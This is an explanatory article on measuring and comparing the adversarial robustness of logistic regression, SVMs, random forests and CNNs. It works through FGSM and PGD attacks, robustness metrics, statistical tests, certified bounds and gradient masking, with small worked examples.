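# Comparing classical classifiers with convolutional networks under adversarial attack

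## The classifiers, the attacks and the comparison

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "7" to a picture of a handwritten digit. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, while a person would still read it as before. Researchers often compare several kinds of classifier on such inputs, typically by training logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest and a convolutional neural network (CNN) on the same data, attacking all four and reporting which keeps the most accuracy. That model may do best because of the kind of model it is, but the result may also depend on whether the attack works better on the other models, how much change the study allowed, how carefully the model was tuned, or whether it had a defence that the others lacked.

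### How each model turns an input into a label

Take an image of four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white): x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4). **Logistic regression** multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Suppose training has produced the weights w = (3, −2, 1, −1) and the constant b = −1.5. The score is then

w·x + b = 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.6.

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this score into a probability of 0.65. Because that is above one half, the model predicts "positive". For ten digits instead of two classes, the model computes one score per class and picks the class with the largest score. This version is called softmax regression.

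A **linear SVM** computes the same kind of weighted sum and predicts the label from its sign, but training chooses the weights differently. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary, and the margin is the gap between that boundary and the nearest training examples. Training favors a wide margin but penalizes every example inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary. With the weights above, the straight-line distance from x to the boundary is 0.6/√15 ≈ 0.15.

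A **kernel SVM** sums over training examples instead of pixels:

f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a training example, αᵢ is its learned weight, which can be positive or negative, and the kernel K measures how similar x is to xᵢ. Many texts also add a constant to the sum. The usual kernel is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. If γ = 1 and only two examples contribute, one with weight +1 at squared distance 0.5 from x and one with weight −1 at squared distance 1, the score is 0.61 − 0.37 = 0.24, so x is classified as positive. The boundary can curve because each example mostly affects the scores of nearby inputs. Any model that uses this sum is called a "kernel machine", whatever rule sets the α's.

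A **random forest** consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, and returns their majority vote. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether pixel 3 is below 0.45, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a label. Lowering pixel 3 from 0.50 to 0.46 doesn't change the result of that test, but lowering it to 0.44 does and may change the tree's vote. Because the forest's output changes only in steps, an attacker has no slope to follow.

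A **CNN** learns filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds the products. A filter (1, −1) sliding along the row 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 gives 0 and then 0.8, so its output is zero where the pixels are equal and larger at the edge. The network passes these outputs through a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero, and feeds them to the next layer of filters. The last layer computes one score per class, much as softmax regression does. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a small CNN for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The network had a layer of 32 filters, a layer of 64, and then 1,024 ordinary units. Some authors call the filters "kernels", but they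 are unrelated to the K of a kernel SVM.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, also includes the attacker's goal, which may be to get one particular wrong label or any wrong label. The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, or only some of these. The comparisons discussed here concern evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs at test time but not the training data. The application often further limits what the attacker can change. For example, an attacker can easily add objects to a malicious PDF, but removing one may break the file.

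An attack on an image may usually change any pixel, as long as the change is small. A norm measures the size of the change, and four norms are in common use. The table applies them to two changes to the four-pixel image, one concentrated in two pixels and one spread over all four.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
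| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm and stated units. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows the spread-out change but not the concentrated one, while an L0 budget of two pixels allows only the concentrated one. Some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 in one paper is 8/255, or about 0.03, in another.

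Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation allowed by the budget. For n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and c(x) for the label the model returns,

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) × the number of i for which c(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a test set has five images. The model misclassifies one without any change, and the smallest L∞ changes that make it misclassify the other four are 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20. Clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.05, 40% at ε = 0.10 and zero at ε = 0.25. The first image counts as a failure at every ε because the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged.

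The definition is hard to check because it covers all δ in a continuous range, and nobody can try every one. In practice, a researcher runs an attack, which is a search for one δ that causes a misclassification.

### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse (usually the same loss that training tried to reduce), and it changes the input in a single step:

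x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For the logistic regression above, with "positive" as the true label, the gradient at x is about (−1.06, 0.71, −0.35, 0.35). FGSM uses only the signs of these values and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.1 the image becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5). Its score is 2.1 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the probability of "positive" drops to 0.48 and the predicted label flips.

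That took a change of a tenth of the brightness range, on an image the model had classified with low confidence. Real images have far more pixels, which makes the attack much more effective. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n gets. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84, which is enough to lower a model's confidence in the right answer from 98% to 2%.

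On a CNN the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that looks harmful at x may stop being harmful halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Suppose the first pixel starts at 0.8, the budget is 0.1, α is 0.04 and every gradient step darkens the pixel. The first three steps give 0.76, 0.72 and 0.68; the last is below the floor of 0.70, so the projection resets it to 0.70. A separate clip keeps pixels between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the region, and can repeat the run from other random points in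 case one fails. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3.

The extra steps made the attack more effective against a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8 out of 255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. These three figures are measured robust accuracy, the accuracy left after a particular attack. Measured robust accuracy can only equal or exceed the robust accuracy, so the network's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 45.8%.

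FGSM and PGD are normally white-box attacks, which use the target model's parameters. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and applies them to another. A decision-based attack uses only the labels the target returns. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) places attacks that use the model's scores but not its parameters between white-box and decision-based attacks. FGSM and PGD need a gradient, and a random forest has no usable one, so a study that includes a random forest has to attack it differently, and its models are then no longer compared under the same test.

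### Why researchers run the comparison

One reason for the comparison is to find out whether the weakness is specific to deep networks or common to learned classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples famous in 2014 by showing that changes too small to see could fool networks that recognise objects. Many readers took this for a defect of deep learning, but Goodfellow and colleagues showed that shallow models are vulnerable too. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under FGSM at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits at the same budget, softmax regression misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a neural network 89.4%. The ten-point gap is weak evidence that the network is safer, because FGSM takes a single step and may miss changes that would have fooled it, which makes 89.4% a lower limit on the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues also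 argued that deep networks, unlike linear models, can at least represent a function that resists small changes, though ordinary training gives no reason to expect them to learn one. By 2017, Han and Rubinstein's *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* listed SVMs, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers alongside deep networks as models that evasion attacks fool easily.

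Security researchers had begun studying attacks on classifiers a decade earlier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game and computed the changes that would get a spam email past a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word, with the least effort. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) then used gradient descent against SVMs and neural networks that detect malicious PDFs. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. The RBF-SVM was harder to evade and the neural networks seemed harder still, but largely because the attack stalled where their gradient was close to zero. The attack on the neural networks made progress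 again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones.

They also wanted to know which model to choose for a security task. Clean accuracy can be useless for this. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2014 experiment on two spam filters, a linear SVM and a logistic regression, that were equally accurate on unaltered email. Logistic regression held up better when a white-box attacker added the words typical of legitimate mail that most helped spam get past the filter.

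People who design defences need the comparison too, because a score under attack means little without a baseline. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on attacked images, and it kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3. The same design with ordinary training fell from 99.2% to 6.4%. Including a classical model would show whether a simpler choice could have provided some of the same robustness.

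Published rankings place some classical models among the least robust and others among the most robust. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) found that random forests were among the most fragile models they tested and that an RBF-SVM was apparently the hardest to evade. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, report that kernel machines are more robust than CNNs with standard training.

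## Which number to compare

Suppose a study attacks two models on the same 100 images. Model A classifies 99 correctly before the attack and 60 after it, while model B classifies 90 correctly before and 58 after. Even if the attack finds every adversarial example within the budget, so that the figures after the attack are robust accuracy, which model looks more robust depends on the measure.

### Four measures of robustness

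| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 90% | A |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 58% | A |
| Accuracy drop | 39 points | 32 points | B |
| Attack success rate | 39/99 = 39.4% | 32/90 = 35.6% | B |

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify, so the denominator is 99 for A and 90 for B. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes accuracy under attack over all test inputs but the success rate only over those the model initially classified correctly, and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) uses the same definitions. In the example, A classifies nine more images correctly than B before the attack, loses seven more to it, and still has two more correct afterward.

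Robust accuracy is the number to use for estimating how often a system will be right if every input is attacked. The success rate matters to an attacker who has an image that the model classifies correctly. The drop measures how much of its ordinary accuracy a model loses under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call this quantity the boundary error, because it counts the inputs that a model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. They show that the total error under attack is the ordinary error plus the boundary error, which is 1 + 39 = 40% for A and 10 + 32 = 42% for B.

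The drop and the success rate have a serious flaw as rankings, which is that a useless model gets a perfect score on both. Take a classifier that answers "7" whatever the picture. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, its clean accuracy is 10%. No attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 10%, its drop is zero and its success rate is zero. Less extreme versions of this problem affect real comparisons. If a logistic regression has much lower clean accuracy than a CNN, it has fewer correct answers to lose, and its drop may be smaller for that reason alone. (Some studies avoid this by tuning the models to the same clean accuracy.)

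Robust accuracy can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-class problem in which the true label alternates over intervals of width ε. A classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of zero on this problem, while one that always answers "positive" gets 50%, the best possible. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report clean accuracy too.

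The smallest perturbation is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model misclassifies. It doesn't require a budget, and it gives a number for each input instead of one for the whole test set. Yadav and colleagues' 2026 study of kernel machines, for example, compares models by the ratio of these distances on each input. To get a single figure per model, researchers usually take the mean or median. The result depends on how they treat inputs that the model misclassifies before any perturbation, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified. In the earlier example of five images, the model misclassified one, and the other four had smallest perturbations of 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20. The median is 0.06 if the misclassified image counts as zero and 0.09 if it is left out.

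### Why one budget is not enough

A list of smallest perturbations also gives the robust accuracy at every budget, since the robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. Plotting it against ε gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single budget with such curves, plotting error instead of accuracy.

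Two classifiers' error curves can cross as the attack budget grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers that both separate a toy dataset perfectly. One has a smooth boundary that runs close to half the points and far from the rest, and the other has a winding boundary at a moderate distance from all of them. The smooth classifier gets half the points wrong at budgets of both ε and 2ε, while the winding one gets none wrong at ε and all of them wrong at 2ε.

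The same thing happened with real networks. Risse and colleagues attacked five CNNs on CIFAR-10. The networks had the same design, but their makers had trained them differently. The table gives their accuracy after the attack, converted from the error rates in the paper.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
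| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst perturbed version of each training input, ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 normally use budgets in this range, so an author could pick any of the three without raising suspicion. The network with standard training ranks last at all three, so testing at any one of them would have been enough to show that.

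Risse and colleagues also prove that two classifiers' curves can cross any number of times. Given any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. Both classifiers in the proof have perfect clean accuracy, so matching models on clean accuracy doesn't rule out crossings. Checking a second norm doesn't settle which classifier is more robust either. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve horizontally, but the stretch depends on the classifier's weights, so two linear classifiers' curves may cross under L2 and not under L∞.

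Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, Risse and colleagues found that 12 gave results for only one budget and five examined budgets extensively. Dong and colleagues had already used accuracy curves as their main measure in 2019, and found that the ranking of defences could change with the budget and with the number of attack steps. Carlini and colleagues had also recommended extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, partly to check the attack, because any attack that can change an image without limit should succeed, if only by turning it into a picture of something else.

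Individual studies have since adopted curves, but leaderboards mostly haven't. *RobustBench* (2020), a widely used public benchmark, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, at one budget for each norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recomputed AutoAttack rankings at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under L∞ all ten defences for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, moved by at least two. Some of this movement may be noise, because the tests used 1,000 images and a handful of images can reorder models with nearly equal scores. But some differences are far too large to be noise. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks kept 58.9%, but their order reversed at larger budgets.

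To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the pool. The network with 58.9% scores slightly higher on this index, 60.4 to 59.5. The area equals the mean smallest perturbation with misclassified inputs counted as zero (0.082 for the five images above), so it depends partly on clean accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that this makes it unfair to compare areas between models with different clean accuracies. An area also doesn't show whether a model is strong at small budgets or at large ones, so it is a poor substitute for the curve, though it may be a reasonable summary to print next to it.

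When accuracy curves cross, the comparison depends on which attack budgets matter. If the application limits the attacker to a known ε, the accuracy at that ε is the right number. Otherwise, the distance between images of different classes sets an upper limit on ε. Risse and colleagues found pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes that were only 0.27 apart in L∞, whereas the closest such pair in MNIST was 0.88 apart. A lead that appears only at a budget of 0.3 could therefore matter on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 an attacker with that budget can turn some images into real images of another class.

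### Which test inputs to attack

Some studies attack only the inputs that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. Each model's clean accuracy on this subset is 100%, so the accuracy drop and the attack success rate both equal one minus robust accuracy, and all three measures rank the models the same way. Using the same inputs for every model also allows the smallest perturbation that fools each model to be compared image by image.

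The drawback is that the subset is easier than the full test set, and the weakest model largely determines what is in it. Suppose A correctly classifies all 90 images that B does, plus nine more. Under attack, B still gets 58 of the 90 shared images right (64.4%), and A gets 60 of its 99 right. A's score on the shared images depends on how many of the extra nine survive the attack. It is 51 of 90 (56.7%), below B's, if all nine survive, and 60 of 90 (66.7%), above B's, if none do. B misclassified the extra nine even without an attack, so they may well be easy to attack for A too, in which case the restriction would favor A. Adding a fifth, worse model to a study of four would change the subset and possibly the order of the original four.

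Research on language tasks provides some evidence that this general kind of selection matters. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines test sets filtered to remove items that are easy for a chosen model. With the strongest filter, all the tested models scored between about 35% and 45% on two datasets, so getting a few more items right could change a model's rank considerably. The common-subset rule removes hard items rather than easy ones, but it also makes the test set depend on particular models. A study can avoid this problem by reporting robust accuracy on all inputs and using the common subset only for an additional image-by-image comparison.

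### Sampling error and paired tests

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on a small sample of the test set. An accuracy p measured on n inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. At 50% accuracy, the interval is about ±10 points with 100 inputs, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. A's two-point lead over B on 100 images is therefore too small to show that A is more robust in general.

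Now suppose the study used 1,000 images, with A correct on 600 after the attack and B on 580. Treating these as two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.36, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 36% of the time between equally robust models. But they aren't independent samples, because both models saw the same images. McNemar's test makes use of this. As *C2-Faith* (2026) explains, each input falls into one of four groups (both models right, both wrong, only A right, only B right), and the test looks only at the last two. With b inputs that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the statistic is

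(b − c)²/(b + c),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05.

If b is 120 and c is 100, the statistic is 400/220 = 1.8, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If b is 30 and c is 10, the statistic is 400/40 = 10, and p is about 0.002. The accuracies are 60% and 58% in both cases. The test is more sensitive in the second case because the models agree on 960 of the images. An image that is easy or hard for both models adds noise to each accuracy but doesn't affect the difference between them. If the two models' successes were unrelated, pairing would bring almost no benefit.

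*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which involves no attacks, reports two language models whose confidence intervals overlapped on 546 shared test items. But one model alone was right on 17 items and the other alone on 6, which gave a p-value of 0.035. After a correction for the four pairs of models tested, the p-value rose to 0.104. Such a correction matters even more in robustness studies. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Four classifiers make six pairs, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.008. Testing every pair at five attack budgets would lower it to about 0.002.

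### Training seeds and attack restarts

McNemar's test compares two trained models, not two kinds of model. A CNN starts from random weights and a random forest draws random samples of the data, so training either one again with a different random seed gives a somewhat different classifier. A regularized logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so it hardly changes. To measure this variation, the researcher has to train the model several times, not just attack more images.

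Published estimates of the variation between training runs differ widely. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) trained a defended CNN four times on CIFAR-10 and found a mean accuracy under L∞ attack of 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. It measures certified robustness, which is stricter because it requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction on a given input. The smaller figure may be typical for accuracy under attack, but even then a two-point lead from one training run per model is weak evidence.

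The results of attacks that start from random points also vary between runs, but averaging them would be a mistake because an attacker needs only one success. If two runs each leave 60% accuracy and succeed on entirely different images, the average is 60%, but the model classifies only 20% of the images correctly in both runs. *ME-Net* (2019) therefore counts an image as correct only if no run fools the model.

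How much restarts matter depends on the attack and the model. When *RobustBench* repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds, the results barely changed. For a pretrained network with adversarial training in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a 100-step attack without restarts left 57.2% accuracy, while an outside evaluator's attack with 1,000 restarts left 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling error could explain part of the difference. Restarts may also leave a ranking unchanged. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input raised the attack's success rates, but the type of network that was more vulnerable in the original runs generally stayed more vulnerable.

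## When an attack result is exact and when it is only a bound

More restarts can lower a model's measured robust accuracy, but no number of restarts proves that the search was complete. An image still classified correctly after the attack may have an adversarial example that the attack missed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Upper and lower bounds

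A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certificates. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation of an image changes the model's prediction, so it holds against any attack method, as *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) points out. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy. If the attack fails on an image that has no certificate, whether the model is robust on that image remains undecided.

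Suppose a study tests two models on 100 images at the same budget and then attacks model B again with a stronger method.

| | Certified | Survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 70 | 55% to 70% |
| Model B, first attack | 40 | 60 | 40% to 60% |
| Model B, stronger attack | 40 | 52 | 40% to 52% |

After the first attack, the intervals overlap, so despite A's apparent ten-point lead, the true figures could be 55% for A and 60% for B. The stronger attack lowers B's upper bound to 52%, below A's lower bound of 55%, so A is more robust on these images however its 15 undecided ones turn out. A's lower bound must exceed B's upper bound to show that A is more robust. Attacking A harder or certifying more images for B wouldn't have helped, because that would change only A's upper bound and B's lower bound.

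Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, provide a real case in which the bounds don't overlap. They attacked nine defended MNIST networks at an L∞ budget of 0.3. One of these, whose makers had trained it for provable guarantees, has a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack left it with 93.96%. None of the other eight kept more than 92.83%, so it is the most robust of the nine on this test set. The figures in the original papers favored a network by Atzmon and colleagues, with 97.35% against 96.38% for the verified one, but AutoAttack cut Atzmon's network to 90.85%. (The proof covers only the 10,000 test images. A lead of half a point over the runner-up is about as large as the sampling error, so it might not hold on new digits.)

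### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For a binary linear classifier, nobody has to search. The smallest perturbation, measured in the norm Lp, is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm Lq is called the dual of Lp, and the formula follows from how far a change δ can move the score. The shift is w·δ. By Hölder's inequality, it can't exceed ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, and for any w there is a δ that reaches this limit. The attacker has to shift the score by |w·x + b| to reach the boundary, so the smallest change that does this has size |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

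Take w = (3, −4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5). The score is 3 − 2 = 1.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest perturbation | Change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.2 | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.143 | (−0.143, 0.143) |
| L1 | largest weight = 4 | 0.25 | (0, 0.25) |

An L∞ attacker can move every pixel by the full amount, so all the weights count. An L1 attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight. Comparing the distance with ε for each correctly classified input gives the exact robust accuracy, so the upper and lower bounds coincide. (Tree ensembles also have an exact solution, but it takes much more computation.)

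Two complications come up with real images. The first is that pixels have to stay between 0 and 1. Keep the same weights, but let b = 2.7 and x = (0.1, 0.5), so that the score is again 1. The formula still gives an L∞ distance of 0.143, but the first pixel can only fall by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3. The second pixel has to supply the remaining 0.7, and that takes a change of 0.7/4 = 0.175. In general, the most an L∞ attacker can lower the score is

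Σ |wᵢ| · min(ε, roomᵢ),

where roomᵢ is how far pixel i can move in the harmful direction before it reaches 0 or 1. For other norms, the limits on the pixels lead to a simple convex optimization problem, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes, and standard solvers can find the exact answer. Ignoring the limits gives a distance that is too small or just right, which makes it a valid lower bound. It may be a loose one on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction.

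The second complication is that most datasets have more than two classes. If the model gives the correct class y the score s_y, the distance to the boundary with class k is (s_y − s_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖_q, and the size of the smallest successful perturbation is the minimum of these distances over all wrong classes. *DeepFool* (2015) describes the L2 version, which projects the input onto the nearest of these boundaries. With ten digit classes, this takes nine short calculations per image.

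### The same attack can be exact on one model and weak on another

For binary logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a multiple of the weight vector w. FGSM therefore moves every pixel by ε in the direction that hurts the score most, which is the best an L∞ attacker can do. The four-pixel image used earlier to explain FGSM had a score of 0.6 and weights whose absolute values add up to 7, so its L∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086. FGSM flips the label at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.08, and the failure proves that no L∞ attack of size 0.08 can flip it. FGSM is still optimal when the pixels are clipped to the range from 0 to 1 afterward, because each pixel still moves as far as it is allowed.

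Li and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that distinguished 0s from 1s, a case where PGD can't improve on FGSM. They ran 40 PGD steps of 1/256 with a budget of 8/256, and the attack reached its final position after eight steps. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 72.96%. Their update rule, as written, doesn't keep pixels between 0 and 1, so 72.96% is the exact accuracy under attack if the attacker may leave that range, but only a lower bound on accuracy if the attacker must stay within it.

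FGSM already stops being exact with three or more classes. Suppose the correct class leads class B by 0.15 and class C by 0.5, and the input has two pixels. Brightening the first pixel lowers the scores of both B and C, relative to the correct class, at a rate of 1. Brightening the second raises B's relative score at a rate of 1 and lowers C's at a rate of 3. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, darkening the first and brightening the second gives B a gain of 0.2, enough to overtake the correct class. But the gradient of the loss weights the two wrong classes by their probabilities, and here C's larger rate outweighs B's on the second pixel. FGSM therefore darkens both pixels. B gains nothing and C gains only 0.4, so the attack fails.

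An attack on a CNN can be far weaker if it stops after one step. Li and colleagues attacked two undefended CNNs, a small one for MNIST and the 16-layer VGG-16 for CIFAR-10.

| | Clean accuracy | ε | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.58% | 0.1 | 75.98% | 69.42% |
| MNIST | 98.58% | 0.3 | 2.63% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 0.01 | 56.46% | 5.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 0.03 | 47.61% | 0.01% |

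If a binary linear classifier had an exact robust accuracy of 30% at ε = 0.03, a study that used only FGSM would rank it well below a CNN like this one, which keeps 47.61% accuracy under FGSM but has almost no robust accuracy. Using FGSM on both models therefore overstates the CNN's relative robustness. Readers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap between FGSM and PGD in the table ranges from under 3 points to more than 50. A fair test holds the threat model constant and uses the strongest attack available for each model.

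Whether an attack result is exact or only a bound affects how to read the FGSM baselines of Goodfellow and colleagues, which include maxout and RBF networks. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network's output is high only near certain points.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
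| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Only the first error rate is exact, but the softmax figure is nearly so, because it is already close to 100% and a stronger attack could barely raise it. The error rates for the RBF and maxout networks are only lower bounds, so the RBF network's advantage over softmax regression may not be real. The RBF network's gradient may have been a poor guide for FGSM, a problem that kernel SVMs share. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks naturally immune, by which they mean that the network has very low confidence when adversarial examples fool it, not that it classifies them correctly. The CIFAR-10 row isn't comparable with the others because its perturbation budget applies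 to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

### Large scores can hide the gradient

Even on a linear model, an attack can fail for a purely numerical reason. Multiplying w = (3, −4) by 100 raises the score at x = (1, 0.5) from 1 to 100, but it doesn't change the sign of the score for any input, so every decision stays the same. The L∞ distance from x to the decision boundary also stays at about 0.143, since 1/7 = 100/700.

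The loss gradient does change. For a positive example it equals (p − 1)w, where p is the model's probability of "positive". With the original weights, p = 0.73 and the gradient is about (−0.81, 1.08). With the larger weights, p differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A computer rounds this p to exactly 1, so a program that calculates (p − 1)w gets zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The model then appears perfectly robust at every budget. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are zero or misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. It can arise unintentionally, because logistic regression with little or no regularization keeps increasing its weights during training when a linear model can separate the training data perfectly.

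If the gradient of the loss vanishes on a linear model, an evaluator can use the distance formula or attack the score instead. A CNN has no such formula to reveal the problem. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the network's original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, made the same attack much more effective.

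### How robust a linear classifier can be

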